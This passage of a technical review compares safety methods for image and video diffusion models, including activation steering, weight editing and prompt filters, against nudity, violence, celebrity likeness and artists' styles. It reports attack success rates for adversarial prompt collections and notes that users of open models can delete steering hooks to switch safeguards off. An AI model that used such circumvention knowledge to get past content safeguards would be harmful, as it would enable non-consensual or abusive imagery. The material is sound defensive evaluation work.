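Both methods get most of their effect from the earlier blocks. When SHIFT removed Snoopy from FLUX, steering only the first third of the double-stream blocks lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.0 to 21.7. Steering only the middle third lowered it to 24.9, only the last third to 26.2, and all of them together to 18.7. Yet SHIFT's classifiers detected Snoopy perfectly in every block. A concept can therefore be easy to detect in a block but hard to remove by steering there, just as the sparse autoencoder features detected objects well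 but steered badly.

The two papers give different reasons why one vector works at every step. Li and colleagues argue that the right direction should stay the same because rectified flow makes the path from noise to image nearly straight. *SHIFT* reports that in schnell, the directions measured in the last two of the four steps differ considerably from the one measured in the first, but that steering the blocks in those last two steps has no effect. Steering there left Snoopy's CLIP score at 26.5, the same as when SHIFT edits only the CLIP summary. Steering the blocks in the first two steps gave 18.8, almost the full effect. By the last steps, the text tokens have little influence on the image, so an inaccurate vector does no harm.

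SHIFT's explanation seems more convincing. CASteer also reused a single step's vectors successfully in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which doesn't use rectified flow.

Neither paper compared blocks or steps for nudity. They used characters, celebrities and artistic styles, and the best blocks for a face or a cartoon character may not be the best for clothing. No one has compared the two methods directly, although both work on FLUX.1 dev.

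### Activation Transport

A fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, which can push some of them outside the range that later layers expect. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, a paper from Apple, instead try to turn the distribution of activations with a concept into the distribution without it. Their method, Activation Transport, treats each number in the activation separately and fits a straight line:

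$$T(a) = \omega a + b$$

To fit it, they collect values of the number from prompts with the concept and from prompts without it, sort both lists, and match the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. Suppose the values are 2, 4 and 6 with the concept and 1, 2 and 3 without it. The best line has ω = 0.5 and b = 0, and it turns the first list into exactly the second. A fixed shift of −2 would give 0, 2 and 4, which has the right average but is too spread out. (The paper's formula for ω divides by the spread of the wrong list, which would give 2 here. This looks like a misprint.)

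A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far to go:

$$a_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a)$$

With λ = 0.5, the value 6 becomes 4.5, halfway to its target of 3. At λ = 1 the method applies the full change it was fitted to make, so an operator has a natural maximum, whereas a steering vector's strength has no obvious upper limit. When removing a concept, Rodríguez and colleagues leave any value outside the range they observed unchanged, because the line may be wrong there. They fit the layers in order with the earlier edits switched on, so each line accounts for their effects.

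Tests of the method used FLUX.1 schnell and a four-step version of SDXL. For styles such as cyberpunk and watercolor, the share of SDXL images in which CLIP detected the style rose from about 12% to 95% at λ = 1, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt.

The other experiment addressed a familiar failure in which a model given a prompt saying "a pink elephant is missing" tends to draw a pink elephant. Rodríguez and colleagues learned maps from 2,048 captions with a pink elephant, a white bear or a gorilla added, and tested them on 512 captions that said the animal was absent. The animals gradually disappeared as λ increased. A method that adds a fixed vector removed them only at strengths that also removed the rest of the picture.

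These image experiments didn't include nudity. The method also treats each number separately, though a concept may depend on several changing together. Still, its central idea could help with the artefacts that strong steering causes, and it would be easy to test on nudity with the same FLUX model as SHIFT.

### Choosing a layer for video

A video model denoises all the frames of a clip together, and its tokens represent small regions of space and time. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, argue that each concept is easiest to separate from everything else at a particular depth. Using their method, CLEAR, they selected block 6 for parachutes and block 18 for nudity. These blocks are in the T5 text encoder, not the video denoiser, so CLEAR resembles Concept Steerers more than SHIFT.

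CLEAR trains one sparse autoencoder on activations from all the encoder's blocks and learns at the same time which block to use. The choice depends on the loss

$$L_{\text{con}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{S_{\text{shared}}}{S_{\text{specific}}}\right)$$

where $S_{\text{specific}}$ measures activity in features that stay quiet on matched prompts without the concept, and $S_{\text{shared}}$ measures activity in features that those prompts also use. If the two are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the specific activity is nine times as large, it is 0.11. Once training has settled on a block, CLEAR subtracts the specific features from the text's activations there.

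In Wan2.2, a video model with 5 billion parameters, CLEAR reduced the share of frames with nudity from 67.3% to 11.1%. A plain steering vector reduced it to 24.5%, SAFREE to 48.7% and a negative prompt to 55.5%. In the smaller CogVideoX-2B, CLEAR reduced the share from 56.1% to 14.6%.

The evidence that nudity belongs to block 18 is weaker than these results suggest. Simple classifiers could tell prompts with nudity from prompts without it in every block, with an error rate of about 4.5% in the early blocks and 0.5% in block 18. When Xie and colleagues tried other blocks in Wan2.2, most of them removed more nudity than block 18 did. They also ruined the match between video and prompt:

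| Block steered | Frames with nudity | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 1.9% | 10.2 |
| 14 | 1.5% | 7.4 |
| 18 | 32.9% | 19.3 |
| 20 | 13.4% | 16.5 |
| 22 | 28.0% | 18.5 |

So block 18 is where CLEAR does the least damage to the rest of the prompt, which is useful but different from being where the model stores nudity. (The 32.9% here also conflicts with the main result of 11.1% for the same block, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

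Even at block 18, the match with the prompt fell from 23.1 to 17.5 in the main experiment. This may be partly because CLEAR treats any feature that showed little activation on the comparison prompts as specific to nudity. It would therefore subtract a feature for something those prompts never mentioned, such as a spaceship.

Motion smoothness hardly changed, at 0.9951 with steering and 0.9953 without. This is expected from an edit to the text encoder, which happens before generation starts and gives every frame the same altered text. The choice of layer therefore affects what the whole clip shows more than how well its frames fit together. Smooth motion doesn't rule out brief failures, though. A result of 11.1% of frames could mean that one clip in nine shows nudity throughout, or that every clip shows it for a ninth of its length. The published averages don't distinguish between these cases,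 which would matter very differently to a service.

### Steering inside the video denoiser

Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, steer the video transformer itself. They generate videos from risky prompts, have a classifier label each one safe or unsafe, and record the average hidden activations during the early denoising steps. They then use supervised PCA to find the direction most strongly related to the labels. With only two labels, this direction is the same kind of vector as CASteer's, pointing from the unsafe average to the safe one. Because REINS takes its labels from finished videos, rather than relying on pairs of prompts as CASteer does, one vector covers unsafe content in general and nobody has to list the concepts.

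REINS adds this vector to every token, and so to every frame, after one chosen block during the first half of denoising. It then rescales each activation channel to its original overall size, because the addition alone can cause oversaturated or drifting colours.

Kundu and colleagues found that information about safety increases steadily with depth, but that steering works best about halfway through the network. Early blocks don't yet represent the content well, and late blocks leave too little computation for the edit to take effect. This agrees with the results from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It is also consistent with CLEAR's choice of a late block, because that block is in the text encoder and the whole denoiser runs after it.

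REINS applies the same edit to every frame, so it shouldn't make objects flicker in and out. But it can't limit the edit to the moment when something unsafe appears, so one violent second in a long scene causes it to alter the whole scene. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* that existing video steering is coarse and likely to steer too strongly. They estimate how an edit at one layer affects later layers, then calculate a separate edit for each layer and denoising step that reaches the target with as little change as possible. They report fewer unsafe videos than with the methods they compared against, while preserving image quality and fidelity to the prompt.

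CLEAR and REINS steered video models with at most 5 billion parameters, less than half the size of FLUX.1. No one has tested whether a single direction is still enough in a much larger video model, or in a clip long enough for the scene to change.

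## The content steering is used against

Researchers test steering against nudity far more often than against any other content. They usually judge the result by counting NudeNet's detections, which include many things that few people would call nudity.

### What a nudity count contains

In CASteer's main test, feet, bellies and armpits made up 342 of the 646 original detections. Steering cut detections by 99% overall and by 98% (from 304 to 7) without these harmless categories, so CASteer's own result hardly depends on them.

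Comparisons between methods depend much more on which body parts count as nudity. The table below regroups the counts that Gaintseva and colleagues published for each body part. The last column also leaves out bare male chests, which many services allow.

| Method | All detections | Without feet, bellies and armpits | Also without male chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 646 | 304 | 258 |
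| SLD, medium setting | 212 | 72 | 46 |
| UCE | 182 | 62 | 51 |
| MACE | 109 | 34 | 25 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| CASteer, clipped | 7 | 7 | 7 |

CASteer has the lowest total, but 21 of the 23 detections left by AdvUnlearn, a weight-editing method, were feet and armpits. On explicit parts AdvUnlearn leaves 2 and CASteer 7. A gap of five detections across 4,703 prompts doesn't show that AdvUnlearn is better, but it does remove CASteer's lead. (AdvUnlearn pays for its result elsewhere: its CLIP score on ordinary COCO captions is 28.1, compared with 31.1 for CASteer.)

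The full count also understates how much nudity SLD removes. SLD reduced the total by 67% and the explicit parts by 76%. The total fell less because SLD left 72 of the 171 bellies, as one would expect from a setting that tends to produce bikinis. Using the full count therefore penalizes a method for leaving people in swimwear.

A holiday photo of a woman in a bikini can add five NudeNet detections to the total (a belly, two armpits and two feet) even though it shows nothing explicit. An oil painting of Venus or a photo for a leaflet on breast self-examination might add fewer, although both show bare breasts. Restricting the count to explicit parts excludes the bikini photo but still includes the other two, because NudeNet ignores context.

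The steering vector has the same limitation. CASteer's prompt pairs differ only in whether they mention nudity, so the vector represents bare skin in general, not what the picture is for. A method that reached a count of zero would have removed the Venus and the medical photograph as well. That would be fine for a children's drawing app, but it would make the setting useless to a publisher of medical textbooks.

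### Separating female from male nudity

Many services have different rules for women's and men's chests, which a single nudity vector can't enforce. Kim and colleagues tested whether SAEParate, their sparse autoencoder trained to keep concepts separate, could distinguish "naked woman" from "naked man". They trained it on activations from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 5,000 COCO captions and a few prompts containing those phrases. They then removed one concept at a time and generated images from the sexual prompts in I2P. The table counts only exposed breasts and genitalia.

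| Concept removed | Method | Female detections | Male detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 340 | 14 |
| Naked woman | SAeUron | 253 | 19 |
| Naked woman | SAEParate | 89 | 14 |
| Naked man | SAeUron | 242 | 15 |
| Naked man | SAEParate | 266 | 0 |

SAEParate separates male from female nudity clearly better than SAeUron, which removed more female than male nudity when the target was men. The separation is still incomplete, because when SAEParate removed naked men, 74 female detections disappeared along with 14 male ones.

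The perfect score for men is also based on only 14 detections, eleven of chests and three of genitals. The result for women is based on many more detections but is weaker, because 89 remained, about a quarter of the original number. Methods that treat nudity as one concept usually leave far fewer. It seems that an operator who wants to remove only one kind of nudity has to accept that more of it gets through.

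Given the same prompts, the unmodified model showed women's exposed breasts and genitalia 24 times as often as men's. A safeguard's I2P score therefore mostly measures how well it prevents nudity in images of women.

### Hate, violence and other broad categories

I2P also has prompts for six categories besides sexual content. For these, Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the steering vectors for all seven categories and applied the average to every prompt. The table gives the share of images flagged as inappropriate, with the Q16 classifier as the main detector. Categories are ordered by how far that share fell.

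| Category | No steering | SLD | CASteer, clipped | Relative fall with CASteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.2% | 52.4% | 20.7% | 66% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 22.1% | 17.6% | 56% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 30.0% | 26.2% | 45% |
| Shocking | 59.5% | 40.5% | 34.0% | 43% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 31.8% | 27.8% | 40% |
| Hate | 44.2% | 22.5% | 29.0% | 34% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 22.1% | 25.6% | 32% |
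| Overall | 48.9% | 33.7% | 25.6% | 48% |

Steering removed nearly all nudity, but it cut the overall share of images with unwanted content by only about half. CASteer did worse than the older SLD on hate and harassment. Receler, a weight-editing method, did slightly better than CASteer on harassment, violence and self-harm, but not overall.

One possible reason is that these categories have no single look. Nude pictures all show bare skin, but a violent picture might show a fist, a wound or a burning street, and a hateful one might depend on a symbol or a few words of lettering. Averaging the activations of such different pictures keeps what they share and dilutes the rest, so the resulting direction may represent little more than a grim mood. The results for illegal activity don't fit this explanation well, because that category had the second-largest fall even though shoplifting, forgery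 and drug dealing look very different from each other.

Averaging the seven vectors probably weakens the edit too. Suppose the seven directions were at right angles to one another. Their average, scaled to length one, would have a component of only $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 0.38, along each. If a patch has three units of hate and nothing else, its dot product with the averaged vector is 3 × 0.38 = 1.13. With β = 2, CASteer subtracts 2 × 1.13 = 2.27 units of the averaged vector, which lowers hate by only 2.27 × 0.38 = 0.86 units, from 3 to 2.14. The same edit with a vector for hate alone would have lowered it from 3 to −3.

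The actual loss should be smaller because real categories overlap; much violent content is also shocking, for example. But a vector that works well for the categories with the most in common will work badly for an outlier, which may explain the poor results for hate. An operator could easily test this by removing hate with its own vector.

Clipping, which stops the edit from adding a concept to patches that lack it, also mattered more for some broad categories than for nudity. Without clipping, the share for hate was 35.5% instead of 29.0%, but the share for self-harm was the same.

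A third possible explanation is the detector, Q16, which flags images as inappropriate without identifying why. The categories describe the prompts rather than the images, so the 44.2% for hate is the share of images from hate-related prompts that Q16 flagged for any reason, including blood or bare skin. A fall to 29.0% doesn't show that a third of the hateful images disappeared, and Q16 might never have flagged an image whose hatefulness lies in a slogan.

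False alarms alone can't explain the remaining 25.6%, because Schramowski and colleagues put the false alarm rate of their own detectors at about 9%. But the baselines differ between papers. For the same unmodified model and the sexual prompts in I2P, Schramowski and colleagues reported that 35% of images were inappropriate, the SteerDiff paper 46%, and Gaintseva and colleagues 60%. Because the results vary this much even without steering, the order of the categories is more informative than the exact percentages.

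### Real people and artists' styles

A face is a much narrower target than violence. It is hard to remove one person without changing others who resemble them or appear in similar contexts. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, released in November, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for eight celebrities, including Barack Obama, Elon Musk and Scarlett Johansson.

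Their method steers the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. A sparse autoencoder turns each token's activation into feature values $z_t$. The method compares prompts that name the target with prompts about other people, and computes a direction $\hat{d}_t$ of length one that points from the others' average, $\mu_t$, towards the target's. It then applies

$$\alpha_t = \max\big((z_t - \mu_t)\cdot \hat{d}_t,\ 0\big), \qquad z_t' = z_t - s\,\alpha_t\,\hat{d}_t$$

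where the strength s lies between 0 and 1. This resembles CASteer's clipped rule, but it measures from the others' average instead of from zero, so it leaves typical tokens alone wherever that average lies. Suppose that average is (3, 2) and the target's is (5, 2), so the direction is (1, 0). With s = 1, a token at (5, 2) moves to (3, 2), and a token already at (3, 2) stays there. The rule also can't overshoot, because even at full strength it stops at the average.

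Shivam and colleagues used ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to compare the faces in pictures made with and without steering from the same prompt and starting noise. The similarity was 0.16 for the targets and 0.76 for related celebrities, such as Joe Biden when the target was Obama. Most of the targets' unsteered pictures scored between 0.45 and 0.66 against each other across different prompts, so a score of 0.16 means that steering had usually changed the target's face a lot.

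These averages cover only the pictures in which the software found a face. It found none in 10 of the 48 target pictures and 2 of the 58 pictures of related people. An operator who wants a different person in the picture would count a missing or ruined face as a failure. The model also generated the reference pictures, which were not photographs, and its faces for some celebrities were so inconsistent (similarity as low as 0.15) that there was little likeness to remove.

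The direction for Elon Musk responds to descriptions of him as well as his name. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that his name did, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55%, while the signal for Bill Gates stayed low. A keyword list of names would miss both phrases. The directions for Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi overlap more than most, so removing one footballer may affect the other.

Shivam and colleagues also tried the same rule without the sparse autoencoder, applying it directly to the text encoder's activations. This erased the targets slightly better but preserved the faces of related people less well, with a similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.85 in the same test with the autoencoder.

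Artists' styles are another common target. CASteer reduced the share of pictures in which GPT-4o recognised the style of the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan from 80% to 5%, while recognition of four other modern artists barely changed, from 83% to 81%. SAFREE left McKernan's style recognisable in 40% of the pictures and UCE in 80%, the same as without any safeguard. CASteer removed Van Gogh's style less completely, and GPT-4o still recognised it in a quarter of the pictures. A less famous artist's style may be easier to remove because the model has seen fewer examples and links less to the name, but this is a guess based on only two artists.

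Both kinds of removal rely on the unwanted person or style entering through the prompt. If a user uploads a photograph, the face is already in the image, and the prompt needn't name or describe anyone. Steering the text encoder away from Scarlett Johansson doesn't prevent edits to a photograph of her, let alone one of somebody's classmate.

### Sexual images of real people

Early in 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent. The results included fake images of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which cites Politico.

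A picture like that counts as a success by the measures used for steering. A bikini covers every explicit body part, so the picture would add nothing to a count of those parts when exposed. The harm is that someone altered Busch's picture without asking her, and the amount of skin showing doesn't measure that.

Steering can't detect consent from the model's activations. Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of herself and asks for a nude version, and her former partner uploads the same photograph with the same request. If both runs start from the same noise, every activation is identical, so any steering rule that depends only on activations must treat the two requests alike. Prompt filters and output filters must do the same, because the text and the finished picture are also identical. To distinguish the requests, a service needs information from outside the generation process, such as proof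 of who the user is and what the person in the photograph agreed to.

A nudity vector can still be useful if the service stops trying to make that distinction. The service could steer every edit of an uploaded photograph away from nudity, which would stop both the former partner and the woman but would probably still allow the bikini.

Consent is now the legal test in the EU for AI-generated intimate content. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, added two prohibitions to the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission hadn't proposed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council of the EU added a ban on "nudifier apps" and AI-generated child sexual abuse material to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European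 Parliament proposed an equivalent ban on non-consensual intimate content.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording of two AI Act prohibitions. The first covers placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material, including video and audio, showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

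The regulation's introductory text lists the intimate parts: genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. This list is close to the NudeNet count without feet, bellies, armpits and male chests. But the law adds three conditions that the detector can't check: the person is identifiable, the depiction of them is realistic, and they didn't consent. The table applies both standards to some typical pictures. Its NudeNet entries are expected results based on the detector's categories, not test results.

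| Picture | Explicit parts for NudeNet to find | Within the EU prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Real woman undressed without her consent | Yes | Yes |
| The same picture, with her explicit consent | Yes | No |
| Real woman put in a bikini without her consent | No | Apparently not |
| Realistic nude of an invented person | Yes | No |
| Painted nude that depicts nobody realistically | Yes | No |
| Medical simulation of a consenting patient | Yes | No |

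The first two rows describe the same picture, so no image classifier could tell them apart. Images like those in the third row helped bring about the ban, but an ordinary bikini edit seems to fall outside it. The regulation excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. Other laws may still apply to such pictures.

The ban prohibits companies from supplying AI systems that are intended to make forbidden images, or systems where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards against them. People and organisations that use a system break the rule only if they use it for the purpose of making such images. If a system is meant to produce intimate images of real people, the European Union expects a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

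The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. UA.News cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day.

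The regulation lists data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filtering as examples of safeguards. It doesn't name representation steering, but the list isn't exhaustive, so steering could count if it demonstrably makes the forbidden images sufficiently unlikely. Safeguards must also take account of foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". This could matter a great deal for open models, where a user may be able to switch off steering by deleting a few lines of code. It is unclear whether that counts as a significant modification. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

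## How reliably filters and steering keep unwanted content out

The most direct way to compare a prompt filter with steering is to run both on the same prompts, with the same image model and detector, but few studies do this. The SteerDiff paper includes a keyword list among its baselines, and the T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark tests filters and internal safeguards on the same prompts. Neither includes activation steering. *RASteer* and a study by Cassano and colleagues test activation steering, but compare it only with other internal methods.

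### Filters and steering on the same prompts

Zhang, He and Chen used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate three images for each I2P prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The keyword list and SteerDiff started from the same vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate images.

| Category | No safeguard | Keyword list | SLD, strong | SLD, maximum | SteerDiff |
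|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 27.27 | 19.48 | 6.49 | 3.90 | 5.63 |
| Harassment | 19.05 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 3.76 | 4.25 |
| Violence | 27.65 | 17.99 | 5.42 | 5.29 | 2.91 |
| Self-harm | 30.34 | 18.23 | 5.24 | 2.25 | 4.74 |
| Sexual | 46.29 | 21.59 | 12.67 | 8.38 | 6.89 |
| Shocking | 35.98 | 22.31 | 11.33 | 6.31 | 6.78 |
| Illegal activity | 18.16 | 10.87 | 3.03 | 2.75 | 3.99 |
| Overall | 30.17 | 17.86 | 7.97 | 5.15 | 4.51 |

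Overall, the keyword list prevented 41% of the inappropriate images, SLD's maximum setting 83% and SteerDiff 85%. (The paper's text gives a reduction of over 95% for SteerDiff, possibly because the detectors passed 95.5% of its images.) The list worked best on sexual prompts (53%) and worst on harassment (23%), probably because sexual content has a more distinctive vocabulary.

The paper's other figure for SteerDiff on sexual prompts, 16.33%, would put it only about five points ahead of the keyword list, but that comparison didn't include the list. Weight editing did well in the same comparison, with RACE leaving 10.22% of images inappropriate, MACE 17.43% and AdvUnlearn 21.13%.

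Refusing every prompt that SteerDiff's classifier flagged would have been safer than steering those prompts. The classifier flagged 99.77% of the 4,703 I2P prompts, so a service that refused every flagged prompt would have let through only about 11. At most 0.23% of the images could then have been inappropriate, compared with 4.51% after steering. The classifier may be less accurate on other prompts, but with any detector, refusing a flagged prompt is at least as safe as steering it, because a refusal produces no image. Steering can be safer only if it also works on prompts that the filter misses.

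Zhang, He and Chen also tested Latent Guard, the filter that compares a prompt with a list of forbidden concepts. It flagged only 30% of the I2P prompts and wrongly flagged 15% of the COCO captions, for an overall accuracy of 58%. Its developers had reported 70% on a similar mix of prompts. A different threshold or mix could explain the gap.

T2I-RiskyPrompt (Zhang et al.) tested nine internal safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including negative prompts, SLD, SAFREE and several forms of weight editing. Each method had to suppress pornography, violence, disturbing images and illegal activity at the same time. The methods that needed no training generally let more of this content through than the fine-tuned ones. None of the nine handled copyrighted characters well, which look very different from one another. The fine-tuned methods blocked more of these characters but made the model's other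 images worse.

The benchmark's custom keyword list did much better on cartoon characters, cutting the share of prompts that led to a risky image from 82.6% to 3.0%. A keyword filter can easily match a character's name, while an internal method has to recognise every way of drawing the character.

### Explicit and implicit prompts

For prompts that explicitly describe unwanted content, a filter is probably more reliable than steering. The text classifier in T2I-RiskyPrompt let only 1.3% of the explicit pornographic prompts lead to a risky image. Steering has to counteract the prompt's influence at every step of image generation. With SHIFT, for example, about a tenth of the nudity detections remained for the I2P prompts that refer to nudity.

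The strongest case for steering comes from implicit prompts, which can produce nudity without mentioning it. Most I2P prompts are of this kind. In *RASteer*'s tests on I2P, SPM, which adds a module that responds to the prompt, reduced NudeNet detections only from 612 to 608. CASteer, which measures nudity in the image's own activations, reduced them to 24.

However, text-based methods sometimes help with implicit prompts. In the SteerDiff paper, a keyword list prevented about half of the inappropriate images from I2P's sexual prompts. SPM also did far better in that paper, reducing the share of inappropriate images in this category from 46% to 23%.

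Measuring the concept in the activations also misses some cases. *RASteer* reports that CASteer's clipping left 21% of the target concept's activations unsteered.

### Adversarial prompts

Safeguards that work on ordinary users' prompts can do much worse on prompts designed to defeat them. Zhang, He and Chen tested several internal methods, but not the keyword list, on four existing collections of such prompts, all with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

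| Method | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 69.4% | 83.1% | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| ESD (weight editing) | 51.0% | 52.8% | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| SPM | 34.0% | 34.2% | 73.3% | – |
| SLD, strong | 14.5% | 62.0% | 92.0% | 48.2% |
| SLD, maximum | 8.5% | 57.5% | 83.7% | 37.3% |
| SteerDiff | 7.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | 25.4% |

A method that blocks one kind of attack may not block another. SLD's maximum setting stopped most SneakyPrompt attacks but hardly any from MMA-Diffusion. SteerDiff was the most consistent method, but 25% to 30% of the attacks in three collections still succeeded against it. If its text classifier mistakes an attack for a safe prompt, SteerDiff doesn't apply any steering.

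Different groups also get different results for the same safeguard. Choi and colleagues found that 78.8% of P4D attacks got past SLD's maximum setting, about twice the rate in this table. The two groups may have chosen different prompts or detector settings.

Attacks also weaken activation steering. Cassano and colleagues attacked two methods that steer with sparse autoencoder features, SAeUron and SAEmnesia. They measured how often each method removed the 20 kinds of object in the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, so the results don't cover nudity. SAeUron's removal accuracy fell from 83.7% on ordinary prompts to 34.2% under attack, and SAEmnesia's fell from 97.6% to 57.5%.

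Using the autoencoder only to find the object and then replacing the patches that contain it didn't reliably help. Under attack, replacement removed 28.3% of the objects with SAeUron's features, which is worse than steering, and 56.2% with SAEmnesia's, which is about the same as steering. Replacement still relies on features that an attack can apparently avoid activating.

Prompt filters have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues tried five attacks against the filters in T2I-RiskyPrompt. One attack often got past the keyword list but did worst against the text classifier, which other attacks got past. The image filters were more vulnerable than the text filters. Combining all the filters helped, but some attacks still succeeded.

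Methods that respond to the image as it forms may be harder to defeat with misleading wording alone. For example, Concept Removal Guidance did far better than SLD on attacks prepared in advance. CASteer and RASteer also respond to the forming image, but *RASteer* includes no adversarial tests of either.

### Repeating the nudity tests

The published results for activation steering look excellent on ordinary prompts. In October 2026, *RASteer* retested several methods in a single pipeline with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the I2P prompts. The RASteer method is a version of CASteer that accounts for retained concepts. The table compares the new NudeNet counts with earlier ones. ESD-x and ESD-u are two versions of ESD.

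| Method | Type | Earlier count | New count | New count without feet, bellies and armpits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 646 or 743 | 612 | 286 |
| SPM | Added module | – | 608 | 284 |
| SAeUron | Activation steering | 18 | 372 | 154 |
| ESD-x | Weight editing | 315 | 274 | 101 |
| UCE | Weight editing | 182 | 130 | 63 |
| ESD-u | Weight editing | 123 | 113 | 26 |
| MACE | Weight editing | 109 | 100 | 28 |
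| RECE | Weight editing | – | 83 | 22 |
| CASteer | Activation steering | 7 | 24 | 18 |
| RASteer | Activation steering | – | 13 | 10 |

SAeUron's detection count is about 20 times as high as its own paper reports. CASteer's count more than tripled, but the method still removed 96% of the detections. CASteer's effectiveness therefore seems fairly well established, while SAeUron's result is in serious doubt.

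When feet, bellies and armpits are left out, CASteer again loses most of its lead over weight editing. It then has 18 detections, and RECE, a weight-editing method, has 22, which is too small a difference to favor either. RASteer does better with 10, but that count comes from its designers.

Some of the remaining detections may be false positives from NudeNet. It detected male genitalia seven times without any safeguard, eight times with CASteer and nine times with RECE. If these detections were correct, effective methods should have reduced them, as they did for female breasts. Male genitalia account for 8 of CASteer's 24 detections and 5 of RASteer's 13.

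### Why the counts disagree

A different detector threshold is unlikely to explain SAeUron's result by itself. A lower threshold would make NudeNet report more body parts for every method, but the counts for all four weight-editing methods with earlier results were 8% to 29% lower in the new test.

The settings could have a larger effect. *RASteer* ran each competing method's official code or released weights with default settings. CASteer works with one steering strength for many concepts, but SAeUron's multipliers for objects ranged from −1 to −30, so a default that suits one concept can be much too weak for another.

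SAeUron also did badly on other concepts in these tests. Van Gogh's style remained recognisable in 98.8% of the images and Snoopy in 72.5%. The autoencoder's training data may be one reason, since SAeUron had already done much worse on styles missing from that data. The edit did have an effect, because it changed images generated from ordinary captions about as much as CASteer did (LPIPS distance of 0.359 compared with 0.351).

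Researchers also know their own method best and have more reason to find good settings for it than for a competitor's. This could make SAeUron look too weak in *RASteer*'s table and too strong in its own paper. The published results don't show which explanation is right, but an independent group could find out by running SAeUron with both sets of settings and the same detector.

Agreement between older tables is weaker evidence than it seems. Cassano and colleagues list the same body-part counts as the CASteer paper for SLD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and SAeUron. Image generation is random, so five separate experiments would almost certainly not match this closely. The counts must have passed from one paper to another. (Cassano and colleagues print totals of 28 for AdvUnlearn and 111 for MACE, but their body-part counts add up to 23 and 109, as in the CASteer paper.)

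The papers also report different starting counts for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, with 612 detections in *RASteer*, 646 in the CASteer paper, 659 in the PromptSan paper, and 743 in the paper by Cassano and colleagues. The lowest and highest counts differ by 131, which is more than the number of detections left after MACE removed nudity. Female breasts account for most of that gap, with 182 detections in the lowest count and 266 in the highest, so ignoring the harmless body parts wouldn't close it.

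Totals from different tables can't be compared directly because their baselines differ. For example, 18 detections out of 743 (2.4%) is nearly the same rate as 13 out of 612 (2.1%). Percentages don't fully solve the problem, because a baseline with many borderline detections may be easier to reduce.

### When stronger steering removes less

Increasing the steering strength β does not always reduce the number of unsafe images. *RASteer* tested values from 1.5 to 4. The NudeNet count was 13 at the default of 2, fell to 4 at β = 3, and rose to 16 at β = 4.

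For other concepts, removal did keep improving as the strength increased. Between β = 1.5 and β = 4, the share of images in which CLIP recognised the erased character fell from 29.5% to 7.9%, and the share in which it recognised the erased artistic style fell from 38.2% to 1.7%.

The rise in the nudity count is hard to explain because RASteer clips its edits, which should keep them from adding nudity to patches that lack it. Very strong edits may still produce values that later layers can't process normally. With β = 4, for example, three units of the concept become −9. NudeNet could also misclassify distorted images. The counts are small, so chance may have contributed too, but they don't support choosing the highest setting. An operator needs to test several strengths on the content they want to prevent, and to look at the images as well as the count.

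### Who controls the safeguard

The results of all these tests apply only while the safeguard is running. A company that hosts a model can keep filters and steering on for every user, so its main concern is how often they fail.

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip the filter and delete the steering hook, the code that edits the activations. *RASteer* presents it as an advantage that operators can enable, disable and combine edits without changing the model's weights. This is useful for a company serving different kinds of customer, but it also lets the user of a downloaded model disable the edits, which is a problem for a developer who wants to prevent misuse.

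In *Empty Space*, Novello and Tonello (2026) argue for weight editing because people with access to the weights can get around output filters and guidance, and can detach added modules such as sparse autoencoders. Their method changes the cross-attention weights directly, so there is no separate part to remove.

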